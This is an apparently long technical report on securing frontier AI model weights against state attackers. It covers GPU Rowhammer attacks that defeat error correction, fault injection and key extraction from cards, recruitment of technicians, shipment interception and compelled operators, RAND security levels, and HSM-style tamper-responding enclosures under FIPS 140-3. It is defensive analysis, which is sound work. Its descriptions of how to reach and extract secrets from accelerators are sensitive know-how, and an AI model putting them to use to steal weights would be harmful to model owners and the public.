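Stealing a key from a purchased card is easier to plan, and fault injection has an advantage over imaging the fuses because the boot processor can already read and decrypt the key, so the attacker doesn't need to know how NVIDIA stores it. Fault injection is also far cheaper than using a laser microscope or an ion beam. Voltage faults probably deserve the most attention of the known ways to attack a GPU's root of trust, even though nobody has publicly shown that they work on one.

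### Rowhammer

Rowhammer also makes a chip produce errors, but the attacker only needs to run a program on the machine. Repeatedly reading one row of DRAM cells makes the neighboring rows leak charge faster, and some bits flip before the next refresh. Modern memory chips monitor for rows with unusually many accesses and refresh their neighbors early. Attackers get around this by mixing in accesses to decoy rows.

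*GPUHammer* reported the first such bit flips on a discrete graphics card in 2025, finding up to eight across four memory banks on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The flips could ruin a neural network's accuracy. Four more attacks followed in 2026.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged a model's accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host computer, with the IOMMU off |
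| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host computer, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host computer, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host computer, with error correction on |

The figures are for the A6000 and come from *GPUThor*, by Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026). They measured their own counts with error correction off and took the counts for the other attacks from the original papers. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of the CPU's memory a device can reach.

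The attacks that took over the host used the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. *GPUBreach* (2026) explains that NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in GPU memory, so a bit flip can change them. A changed entry can give the attacker's program access to the tables, and from there to the rest of the GPU's memory. GPUBreach could also corrupt data belonging to the GPU driver, which runs on the CPU with high privileges.

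NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defense. On these cards, it can repair one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. Lin and colleagues caused so many flips that two or three sometimes fell in the same 16 bytes. With three flips, the GPU treated the error as a single flip, "corrected" the wrong bit and kept running. With two flips, it detected the error but took about 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, and the attacker's program could use the corrupted entry in that time. The two-bit version gave control of the host only if the IOMMU was off. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took under two minutes.

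The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack works on all four cards in the study with error correction on. The paper supports this only for the A6000, because the researchers rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let them turn error correction on. NVIDIA issued a security notice in August 2026, and the researchers plan to release their code in November.

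All these results concern GDDR6, memory that sits on the card around the GPU. Lin and colleagues also tested GPUs with HBM and found no bit flips. HBM is still vulnerable in principle, since Olgun and colleagues flipped bits in HBM2 chips on a test board in 2023. The newer HBM3 in the H100 corrects some errors inside the memory chips, which hides single flips but may not stop several at once. Lin and colleagues leave attacks on such memory to future work.

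Even a successful attack on HBM would be of little use to a data center's operator. The host cannot start programs on a confidential GPU while a customer is using it, so the operator would first have to get malicious code into the customer's software. Rowhammer is a greater danger where several customers share one GPU, or where a customer runs code that other people wrote.

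## What a state attacker inside a data center can do

The attacks described so far differ in how long the attacker needs the hardware, what equipment they must bring, and whether they must also control the host software. A state can afford almost all of them, so the practical limit is access. Even an attacker who has extracted an identity key from a purchased GPU needs access to the right machine to get the weights.

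### How capable an attacker to plan for

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organization RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and described five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to stop attackers in the category with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main physical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
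| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's ordinary data-center security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guards, entry by authorization only, logged visits |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Frequent sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | More guards, no personal devices near the weights, protection from simple eavesdropping on emissions |
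| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision of everyone who enters, rigorous inspection of devices |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the SL5 attacker as about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The full $1 billion would pay for a laser microscope and 660 ruined H100s more than forty times over. RAND adds that an attack costs a state less than the price of a single attack suggests, because the state develops a technique once and then reuses it.

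RAND based its security levels on interviews with about 30 experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on SL4 and SL5, so the upper levels are less certain. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Their views on physical attacks also varied widely.

RAND includes confidential computing from SL4 upward, as part of a design with four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers, and RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. RAND recommended developing devices for machine learning that resemble hardware security modules (HSMs), which store and use cryptographic keys under physical protection.

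RAND has since extended the levels to cover research ideas, but the main attempt to turn SL5 into hardware requirements is a draft by Thiergart and colleagues. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft goes further than NVIDIA's threat model. It requires an accelerator to keep the host out of its memory by itself, whereas Blackwell relies on the CPU's TEE. The accelerator must also have tamper protection wherever it holds plaintext, including its compute cores and memory. Thiergart and colleagues suggest erasing secrets as one response to tampering but leave the mechanism to each organization. They require FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for encryptors between sites but set no FIPS level for accelerators. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

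### Five ways to reach the hardware

| Route | Time with the hardware | Tools | Machines | Attacks that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited technician | Minutes per visit | What one person can carry in | One or a few | Fitting a ready-made memory interposer; hiding a sensor near a power cable |
| Repair or return channel | Days or weeks | A full laboratory | Those that fail | Voltage faults, electromagnetic recording, laser probing, fuse imaging; altering a card before it goes back |
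| Interception during shipping | Hours or days | A workshop or laboratory | Part of a consignment | Fitting interposers or altered boards; taking keys by a method practised on other cards |
| Operator compelled by its government | Months | Anything the state owns | All | Everything above, with full control of the host software; repeated attempts to read HBM |
| Seizure of the site | Hours before the owner reacts, then unlimited | Anything the state can bring | All | Attacks on machines that are still running; later, extraction of keys from the chips |

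The times are estimates. The table assumes that the attacker has already developed the method, because no one has publicly demonstrated most of these attacks on a data-center GPU.

A technician can fit an interposer in about three minutes, but must shut down an ordinary server before removing a memory module. The shutdown clears any loaded model from memory and appears in the operator's logs, so the technician needs a repair job as cover. The TEE.fail equipment fits in a briefcase, but it must stay connected while it records, and the attack also requires control of the host software.

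Recruiting the technician may be easier than it sounds because, as RAND points out, recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. They can tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the scheme will slow it down, or pay someone to try out a "demo product". According to a Yahoo News report that RAND cites, the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program used several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz plant. The Yahoo News report relies on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than a document or a recovered device.

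Two hardware changes would help most against this route. Memory encryption that never repeats a ciphertext would stop an attacker from recovering keys by passive listening, and a sensor that records every opening of the case would reveal the attacker's visit.

**The repair channel.** GPUs in large clusters fail regularly. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and attributes more than half of them to GPU faults. Not every fault requires replacing the GPU, but a state that controls a repair shop could expect to receive faulty GPUs often.

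A card in the repair shop no longer holds model weights but still has its fused identity key, and the owner's verifier may already list it as trusted. An attacker who extracts the key without damaging the card can send the card back and use the key elsewhere. The operator can prevent this without new hardware by permanently delisting every card that leaves the building and destroying it instead of repairing it. This may mean giving up a warranty replacement, which is a small sacrifice to protect a frontier model.

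### Interception and its track record

A server in transit holds no weights, so someone who intercepts it can only alter it or take its keys. Recording each GPU's identity at the factory doesn't expose the alteration, because the card still has its genuine key. An implant added in transit must later get its data out of the building. If the servers are in a shielded room with no outside network, the attacker will probably need a person inside to collect the data.

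States have intercepted hardware before. The strongest evidence dates from 1984, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) shipped home equipment from American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad, X-rayed it, and found Soviet bugs in 16 electric typewriters. The agency's declassified history describes the bugs, which Soviet agents had probably installed while the typewriters were in transit.

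The closest precedent for an attack on a GPU server comes from the NSA. An internal document from 2010, which Glenn Greenwald published in *No Place to Hide* (2014), describes staff intercepting shipments of servers and routers, installing implants, repacking the equipment and sending it on. In one case an implant made contact several months later. The evidence is the agency's own account in a leaked document, not a recovered device.

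Some states have gone further and controlled the supplier. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the encrypted messages of dozens of countries for decades. An internal CIA history and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry support this account. In September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had bought through intermediaries exploded in Lebanon, and Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation.

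The most famous allegation about servers has much weaker evidence. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards used by Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. RAND also lists Chinese attacks on server hardware only as alleged.

None of these cases involved an AI accelerator, but they show that states can tamper with selected shipments and sometimes with a whole product line. To resist this, an accelerator would need tamper sensors that run on a battery from the factory until delivery.

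### A compelled operator or a seized site

The operator controls both the hardware and the host software, can take a server out of service without raising suspicion, and employs the people who would otherwise notice. If it can reload the same model after each failure, it needs thirteen successes in total, not thirteen in a row, to read a trillion-weight model from thirteen H100s. If each attempt had, for illustration, a 50% chance of success, this would take about 26 attempts on average. Even if every attempt ruined a card, those 26 cards would be worth less than $800,000 in total.

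Governments have legal means to enlist a data center's operator. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to support state intelligence work. In 2024 the United States expanded the range of companies it can order to help with surveillance of foreigners, adding some that only have access to communications equipment. Neither law mentions model weights, and no government is publicly known to have ordered an operator to tamper with a GPU server. RAND mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, and warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in a country whose intelligence services use state power in domestic operations.

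If the data center's operator also owns the model, its government can order it to hand over the weights, and no chip can prevent this. Tamper resistance matters when a different company owns the model, preferably one in another country, and keeps the decryption key for the weights there.

Seizing a data center gives an attacker all the machines at once but also alerts the owner. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint, according to press reports cited by RAND. The soldiers apparently wanted to cut off the internet rather than steal data, but the case shows how quickly a state can take control of such buildings.

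After a seizure, the owner can stop releasing keys, so the weights most at risk are those already in GPU memory. The owner could program the CVM to erase them if it stops receiving signed messages from headquarters. But the host can pause the CVM, since confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a program will keep running. A paused CVM can't erase anything, and the GPU's memory may keep its contents while the power stays on. The accelerator would therefore need its own timer and a way to erase its memory without the host's help.

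### The case for guarding the building

The main alternative to tamper-resistant chips is to keep attackers away from ordinary ones. Thiergart and colleagues base their rules for doing this on the US government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence.

- **Entry.** People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. At least two authorized people must be present at all times, and they must escort anyone without the highest clearance.
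- **Walls and emissions.** The walls, floor and ceiling form a complete enclosure, with shielding against radio signals. Separate power conditioning prevents outsiders from learning anything from the power lines, and wireless devices are forbidden.
- **Alarms.** Guards must respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open and within 15 if it is in approved containers.
- **Networks.** Machines that hold the weights have no outside connection, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them.

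These measures protect the whole server at once, including the memory bus and the links between GPUs, and they work with chips already on sale. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* claims that operators could build SL5 facilities for running trained models today with proven technologies, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. That is more optimistic than RAND's 2024 assessment, but it applies to purpose-built sites, not general cloud computing.

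Guards are also cheap compared with GPUs. At $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s cost $1.5 billion. A hundred extra guards and escorts at $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, or a little over 1% of that. The shielding and slower maintenance would add to the cost, but the operator would not have to wait for a new generation of chips. An operator can also combine the two approaches by putting the racks or the whole room inside a tamper-sensing enclosure.

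Most commercial sites fall far short of this standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data-center standards rarely recommend sufficient emissions controls outside classified settings. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted a guideline for AI data centers. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the draft calls for several layers of protection and sometimes physical isolation from networks.

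Some of the controls are weaker against physical attacks than they look. A five-minute response may come too late to stop someone who can fit an interposer in three minutes, although the operator would then know to take the server apart. Limits on network speed help against hackers but not against someone in the room, who can carry out a terabyte on a memory card the size of a fingernail or an extracted 256-bit key on a scrap of paper.

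Inspection has limits too. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical components, before first use and periodically afterward. X-rays would probably reveal an interposer, but an edit to a few wires on a 5-nanometer-class die is far too small for them to show. Under the draft, organizations should test accelerators' security features on a sample before accepting a delivery. This can catch a fault that every card shares, but would probably miss a few altered cards. If an attacker alters 10 cards in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 500 has only about a 40% chance of including even one of them.

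Apple inspects servers more thoroughly for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from its customers' devices. According to its *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again when it reaches the data center, while an outside observer monitors the process. The server gets a certificate only after these checks, and customers' devices refuse to send data to a server without one. Apple also routes requests so that an attacker who controls a few servers can't choose whose data they receive. This routing would not help a model's owner, because every server that runs a complete copy of a model holds the same weights.

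### Proving where a machine is

A remote customer can't see a data center's guards, and ordinary attestation reports what is running but not where. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence about the location using the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what a machine loads as it starts.

1. The cloud provider issues certificates for the TPMs in its own data centers.
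2. When a CVM starts, the CPU records hashes of its software. A virtual TPM, tied to the physical one, keeps a separate record of the same software.
3. The customer requests a signed report of each record and checks that the two match and come from the same machine.

Someone with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU's report on their own machine, but they have no provider-certified TPM to accompany it. Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and proved, in a formal model, that its guarantees hold even if the host software is malicious. AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet keep the running record of loaded software that the method needs. The GPU's report would also have to be tied to the CVM, or an attacker could still use a GPU report from another machine.

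The proof assumes that the provider is honest about its hardware and protects it. A certificate identifies a TPM, not its location, so if someone removes the server from the building, the provider has to revoke the certificate. Rezabek and colleagues trust providers because a provider that attacked its own customers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

This argument is reasonable for a company acting on its own. It is much weaker if a government gives the company a secret order, because the company then has no free choice, and secrecy protects its reputation. The same problem affects guards, cameras and two-person rules, since the operator employs the guards and stores the recordings. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the organization's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the facility. The draft lists as an open question whether such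 self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Chuang and colleagues conclude from TEE.fail that customers "must ensure they trust their cloud".

Guarding the building is therefore probably the better investment for a company that runs its own models in its home country and fears foreign states. The guarding can start now, and it also protects against attacks that a better GPU would not stop. For a company that places its weights in another firm's data center abroad, guards cannot replace hardware that destroys its secrets when attacked.

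Even with that hardware, the owner would still depend on the chip's manufacturer. NVIDIA signs the firmware that its GPUs accept, so a government that could compel NVIDIA to sign altered firmware might not need to open the package. Crypto AG's customers had the same problem because the manufacturer was working for the attacker.

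## How hardware security modules resist tampering under FIPS 140-3

RAND advises building AI accelerators that resemble hardware security modules (HSMs), which are an established product. Banks use HSMs to check the PINs that customers type into cash machines, and the companies that issue web certificates keep their signing keys in them. An HSM does the cryptography itself, so its keys never have to leave it in readable form. The most secure ones also erase their keys when someone tries to open them, which is called zeroization.

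FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), is the US standard for hardware security modules. It sets requirements in eleven areas, including physical security, authentication and self-tests, and takes most of the detail from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the product, then NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the findings and issue a certificate. Each area gets a level from 1 to 4, and the product's overall level is the lowest of these.

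### The four physical levels

The test laboratory atsec (2019) summarizes the physical requirements in a table, and AMD's *Physical Security* adds detail on the two highest levels.

| Level | What the module must have | What happens when someone opens it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Nothing |
| 2 | An opaque covering or enclosure that shows signs of tampering | It leaves visible damage, such as a broken seal |
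| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard coating, with no way to reach the circuits with a probe through openings; sensors on any covers and doors | Opening a cover erases the keys; cutting through a wall may not |
| 4 | An envelope that detects tampering anywhere around the module | Breaking through at any point erases the keys |

Levels 1 and 2 don't stop an attacker who doesn't mind being discovered later. A Level 2 seal would help an operator who inspects every server after a technician's visit, but an attacker who buys a card to extract its key can break the seal.

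Tamper resistance increases most between Level 3 and Level 4. A Level 3 module may detect tampering only through switches under its lid, so an attacker who drills through the side has to get past hard material but might not be detected. At Level 4, the envelope has to detect cutting, drilling, grinding and dissolving from every direction.

Unlike other modules, a single-chip module can reach Level 4 without an envelope if prying off or dissolving its hard coating would probably destroy the chip. A vendor that drew the module's boundary around one die could therefore claim Level 4 without a sensor that reacts to opening.

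### Abnormal conditions, faults and side channels

The standard also covers attacks that leave the enclosure closed. A module might reveal its keys if it is too hot, too cold or short of voltage. With environmental failure protection, the module has sensors and shuts down or erases its keys when conditions leave its normal operating range. With environmental failure testing, the module may have no such sensors, but the laboratory takes it outside that range and checks that it stays secure. Level 3 accepts either method, while Level 4 requires environmental failure protection.

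These sensors are suited to sustained conditions, but a voltage glitch may last only millionths of a second, and a slow sensor would miss it. FIPS 140-3 therefore added a separate Level 4 requirement for protection against fault injection, which FIPS 140-2 lacked. Vendors must document the techniques they use and how well they work.

FIPS 140-3 covers side channels, such as power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, in a separate area called non-invasive security. Levels 3 and 4 nominally require the laboratory to test the module's countermeasures, but NIST had not approved any test metrics when it issued its supplement on this area in 2020. A module could therefore get a Level 4 certificate without a side-channel test. A customer worried about an attack like EUCLEAK needs evidence beyond the certificate.

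### The change of standard in September 2026

Many HSMs in use still have certificates under FIPS 140-2. NIST had announced that it would move these certificates to a "Historical" list after September 21, 2026, and *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, by the HSM maker Entrust, describes the move as complete. Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that the products keep working but that federal agencies "should not include" them in new purchases. A certificate's move to the list does not indicate whether the product has a flaw.

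The current test rules come from another international standard, ISO/IEC 24759, which NIST modifies in its SP 800-140 series, and from the certification program's further guidance. FIPS 140-3 is based on the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, but ISO/IEC published a third edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, in February 2025. The new edition does not bind US vendors until NIST adopts it, and it is unclear whether NIST has.

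### Inside a Level 4 card

IBM has made Level 4 hardware for longer than anyone else. Tech Monitor reported that its 4758 card was the first product to reach the top level of FIPS 140-1, the original version of the standard. The current model is the 4770, which IBM (2025) identifies as the Crypto Express8S card in its z16 mainframes.

The IBM 4770 fits into a PCIe slot, like many GPUs. In a public security policy, IBM (2023) describes it as two circuit boards, one that does the computing and one that holds the batteries. It runs a special-purpose version of Linux on a chip with three small processor cores. The policy lists no power inputs except the PCIe slot and the batteries. A PCIe slot supplies at most 75 watts, about a tenth of the 700 watts an H100 can draw. IBM's price is unclear, but comparable cards typically cost several thousand to tens of thousands of dollars.

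An envelope that IBM calls a tamper-detection matrix surrounds the electronics. IBM publishes little about how it makes the current one, but Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* describes the one in the earlier 4758. IBM wrapped the electronics in a thin plastic sheet with zigzag conducting lines running through it, then filled the space around the sheet with resin. The lines and the resin were chemically similar, so an attacker who cut into the package would have trouble finding a line, let alone connecting a wire to it.

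A mesh like this works as an alarm circuit. A controller passes a small current through the lines and measures it continuously. Cutting a line stops the current, and joining two lines changes the resistance. An attacker could try to drill between the lines, so their spacing determines how large a hole can go unnoticed. They could also try to bridge a line before cutting it, but would have to find both ends and match the resistance closely without touching anything else.

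The controller also monitors temperature and voltage. In a soft tamper event, it keeps the keys and holds the card in reset until conditions return to normal. In a hard tamper event, it erases the keys.

| Condition | Card stops but keeps its keys | Card erases its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Below 0 °C | Below −38 °C |
| High temperature | Above 83 °C | Above 90 °C |
| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
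| Battery | No soft limit | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |
| Envelope | No soft limit | Any detected penetration |

The lower temperature limit protects against cold boot attacks, because the card erases its keys before an attacker can chill it to −38 °C. The upper limit would be a problem for a GPU, which can get nearly that hot during ordinary heavy use.

Batteries keep the sensors working while the card is switched off, in storage or in transit. The card also destroys its keys if the batteries run down, because otherwise an attacker could wait until the sensors stopped working. The owner therefore has to replace the batteries in time or lose the use of the card.

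### From a cut trace to erased keys

Suppose someone drills into a 4770 to reach its memory.

1. The drill breaks or shorts a line in the envelope.
2. The tamper controller registers a hard tamper event. It is a hardware circuit, and the card's application firmware plays no part in the response, so an attacker can't prevent it by crashing that firmware.
3. The controller overwrites a small battery-backed memory with zeros or random values. IBM puts the time at less than a millisecond. The controller also clears the keys in the card's working memory.
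4. The card's other permanent secrets, such as the private key that proves its identity, are still in flash memory. But they are encrypted, and the key that decrypts them was in the memory that the controller has just erased.
5. The card can't complete its startup without those secrets, so it never works again. The host computer records the event.

A hardware security module can erase its keys quickly because it holds so little data. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long. The module encrypts most of a customer's keys and sends them to the host for storage, and a single wrapping key inside the module can protect any number of them. By contrast, model weights can fill an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, and overwriting all of it would take about 24 milliseconds even if the memory kept running at full speed during the attack.

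The envelope also blocks many attacks that the standard does not mention by name. If the voltage regulator and the memory are inside the mesh, an attacker can't solder wires to the regulator or fit an interposer to the memory without triggering the mesh.

### Certificates and determined attackers

The 4770 got its Level 4 certificate under the old standard. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) is dated August 18, 2023, and has a sunset date of September 21, 2026. IBM's previous card, the 4769, had the same level and sunset date. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026), dated November 30, shows both firmware versions of the 4770 still under review for FIPS 140-3. The most tamper-resistant card in IBM's range therefore appears to have no active FIPS certificate, although its hardware has not changed.

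The old certificate also covers less than its overall level suggests, because it marks "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. In FIPS 140-2, this heading covered power analysis, timing attacks and fault injection. The card may well have countermeasures against all three, but IBM did not have them assessed for this certificate.

A certificate covers specific hardware and firmware versions running in a specific mode. Under IBM's policy, any other firmware is outside the validation, so a customer who installs a security update may no longer be running the certified configuration. NIST (2025) also states that "no reliability test has been performed" and that neither government gives a warranty.

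Against a state attacker, the more serious limitation is that the standard does not measure how much effort an attack would take. The laboratory checks a list of requirements, but it does not estimate the cost of the cheapest successful attack or how well the envelope would resist a team that had bought fifty cards and practised on them for two years. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, a marketing page from another HSM maker, says Level 4 is designed for places where physical security cannot be guaranteed. That is fair if the threat is a thief or a dishonest technician, but the certificate provides no evidence that Level 4 would protect against a state laboratory.

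The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, come closer than FIPS 140-3 to measuring an attacker's effort. Evaluators look for attacks and give each one points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. Under the guidance for smart cards, they give one score for developing the attack and another for repeating it, then add the two. To get the top rating, AVA_VAN.5, a chip must withstand every attack that scores below 31 points.

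The threshold is high, but a state can exceed it. Under the guidance's point table, an attack scores about 33 if it needs several kinds of specialist, custom equipment, more than a month to develop, and a few days to repeat on a new chip. A chip vulnerable to such an attack can still get the top rating. RAND's top category of attacker has far more people and time than the attack needs. The score also covers only the attacks that evaluators think of, and those who examined Infineon's chip missed the flaw that EUCLEAK exploits.

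HSMs can also get Common Criteria ratings, but the European protection profile that many of them use assumes that the operator keeps the device in a protected environment and limits physical access to it. An AVA_VAN.5 rating under this profile is therefore weak evidence about an HSM in the hands of a hostile operator. The payment industry has its own scheme, which also scores attacks by effort. *PCI-HSM v4.0 certification for CEX8S/4770 on IBM Z16* (Kisley, 2023) announced that the 4770 had passed it with IBM's banking firmware. This is useful additional evidence, although the scheme is meant to deter criminals who want to steal PINs.

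### How certified devices have failed

There appears to be no published case of an attacker penetrating the envelope of an IBM Level 4 card without destroying its keys. Most known failures of certified devices involved bypassing the physical protection.

In 2001, Clayton and Bond, at the University of Cambridge, found that they could extract keys from IBM's 4758 security card without touching its tamper-detecting mesh. The card ran a banking program that accepted commands from the host. By sending permitted commands in an unexpected order, one dishonest employee could make the card export its strong keys encrypted under a weak one. A circuit board costing about $1,000 could then find the weak key in a day or two. The card's Level 4 certificate covered the hardware and the lowest layers of software, but not the banking program.

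Ordinary programming errors can be as damaging. In *Everybody Be Cool, This Is a Robbery!* (2019), Bédrune and Campana described memory bugs in an HSM used by large banks and cloud providers. The bugs let an attacker take control of the device over the network without logging in, and copy every key. They also found a mistake in how the device checked firmware signatures, which let them install a backdoor that survived updates.

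In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed that an Infineon software library generated RSA keys with too little randomness (*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*). The library was in chips with both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates. An attacker could recover a 2,048-bit private key from the public key alone, using roughly $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. No enclosure could have prevented this, because the attack did not require the device. Estonia had to update the certificates on some 750,000 identity cards.

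Some devices failed because the certified boundary left out a step that their security depended on. In January 2010, the German company SySS showed how to unlock encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim that had Level 2 certificates. Software on the user's PC, outside the certified boundary, checked the password and then sent the drive an unlocking message that was always the same. Anyone who sent that message could read the drive, even though its encryption was sound.

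Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson found that two widely used PIN terminals protected their keys with sensors but left the wire between the customer's card and the terminal's processor within reach (*Thinking Inside the Box*, 2008). Both terminals had passed the payment industry's evaluations. On one model, the researchers tapped the wire with a bent paperclip pushed through an existing hole. They could then record the card's details and the PIN, which the keys were supposed to protect, without compromising the keys themselves.

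A confidential GPU server has the same weakness on a larger scale, because the weights pass through the host's memory on their way to the GPU. Even a perfect mesh around the GPU would not protect the weights in host memory, or stop an attacker from requesting them through a bug in the GPU's firmware.

### NVIDIA's certificate for the H100

The H100 has a FIPS 140-3 certificate. Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA obtain it, lists it as number 5446, at Level 2, in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. The certificate probably dates from late July or early August 2026, because atsec's *Cryptographic Testing* dates number 5445 to July 28 and number 5461 to August 5. The H100 had been under test since February 2024.

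Corsec gives only the H100's overall level, which is Level 2. The overall level is the lowest in any area, so the H100's physical security must be at least Level 2. It could be higher, as with some Apple chips that NIST lists at Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. The difference matters little here because Level 3 requires an active response only where a cover or door opens, and a sealed chip package has neither. An H100 could meet either level with a hard, opaque package that shows visible damage after an attack.

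The certificate is therefore consistent with NVIDIA's decision to exclude sophisticated physical attacks. It also has limited relevance to model weights, because FIPS 140-3 protects a module's keys and similar secrets, while weights are ordinary data that the module processes. Even a Level 4 certificate would not by itself require a GPU to erase its weights.

NVIDIA has also submitted the Platform Security Controller, a security engine built into some of its hardware, from its newer Vera CPU, which hosts Rubin GPUs. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026), the controller entered the certification queue on August 21 and was still under review on November 6. It was missing from the list NIST displayed on November 30, so it may have its certificate by now, but NIST hides some entries and vendors can withdraw. Neither that list nor NIST's *IUT List* (2026), which covers products still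 at the laboratories, shows a Blackwell or Rubin GPU.

| | IBM 4770 | NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets held | A few master keys, which protect other keys stored outside | Up to 80 GB of plaintext weights and working data; session keys; a fused identity key |
| Physical boundary | The whole card, inside a mesh | The GPU package, with the host's memory outside |
| Detection of tampering | Mesh, temperature and voltage sensors | Some countermeasures against faults; no published sensor for opening the package |
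| Protection while switched off | Sensors run on batteries | None published |
| Response to tampering | Erases keys in under a millisecond and never works again | None published; session keys and memory are wiped at reset, but the identity key stays in its fuses |
| Testing | FIPS 140-2 Level 4, now Historical; FIPS 140-3 under review; payment-industry certificate | FIPS 140-3 Level 2 overall; physical level at least 2 |

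## Building a tamper-responding enclosure for an accelerator

Wrapping a GPU in an HSM's mesh would add the intrusion sensors and tamper-triggered erasure that the H100 appears to lack. But a mesh works by leaving no openings, and an accelerator needs openings for heat, data and power, and sometimes for repairs.

### Heat

A PCIe slot limits IBM's card to 75 watts. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists a B200 at up to 1,200. Trade reports put Rubin at roughly 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on the configuration.

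An HSM's mesh usually sits in resin, which conducts heat poorly. Götte and Scheuermann (2022) calculated in *Can't Touch This* that a layer of heat-conducting resin 5 millimeters thick and 5 centimeters square becomes 2 °C hotter on one side than the other for every watt that flows through it. If the chip can be at most 60 °C hotter than the surrounding air, only 30 watts can escape through the resin, compared with 600 watts through a good cooler pressed directly onto the chip.

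| Device | Power | Temperature difference across the resin layer |
|---|---|---|
| HSM card | Up to 75 W | 150 °C |
| H100 | 700 W | 1,400 °C |
| B200 | 1,200 W | 2,400 °C |
| Rubin | About 1,800 to 2,300 W | 3,600 to 4,600 °C |

HSM cards avoid overheating because they spread their heat over a larger area and can run below the limit, but a GPU can't do this. To carry 1,200 watts through the same area with a temperature difference of only 20 °C across it, the resin would have to be about 0.04 millimeters thick, thinner than a typical hair, while still holding a mesh.

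Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the enclosure's boundary. It can run between the chip and its cooler, where it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, or it can surround the cooler too, so that air or liquid has to cross it. For air, they suggest a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, with radio sensors to detect changes in its shape. For liquid, the pipes could pass through the boundary, or a closed loop inside could transfer heat to an outside loop through a heat exchanger at the boundary. The closed loop looks best for racks that already use liquid cooling, because no pipe runs from outside to the chips. An attacker could still cut through the exchanger, so it would need its own sensors.

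### Connections, repairs and storage

HSMs route power and data wires along a winding path between layers of mesh, so an attacker can't push a probe straight through. This works for a small number of fairly slow wires. VentureBeat gives the NVLink bandwidth of each GPU as 1.8 terabytes per second for Blackwell and 3.6 for Rubin. At 200 gigabits per second per pair of wires, Blackwell needs 72 pairs. Such fast signals fade and distort on long, thin traces, so they need short, direct routes through the wall. Encryption protects the data on these wires, but an attacker could still push a probe through the gaps around them.

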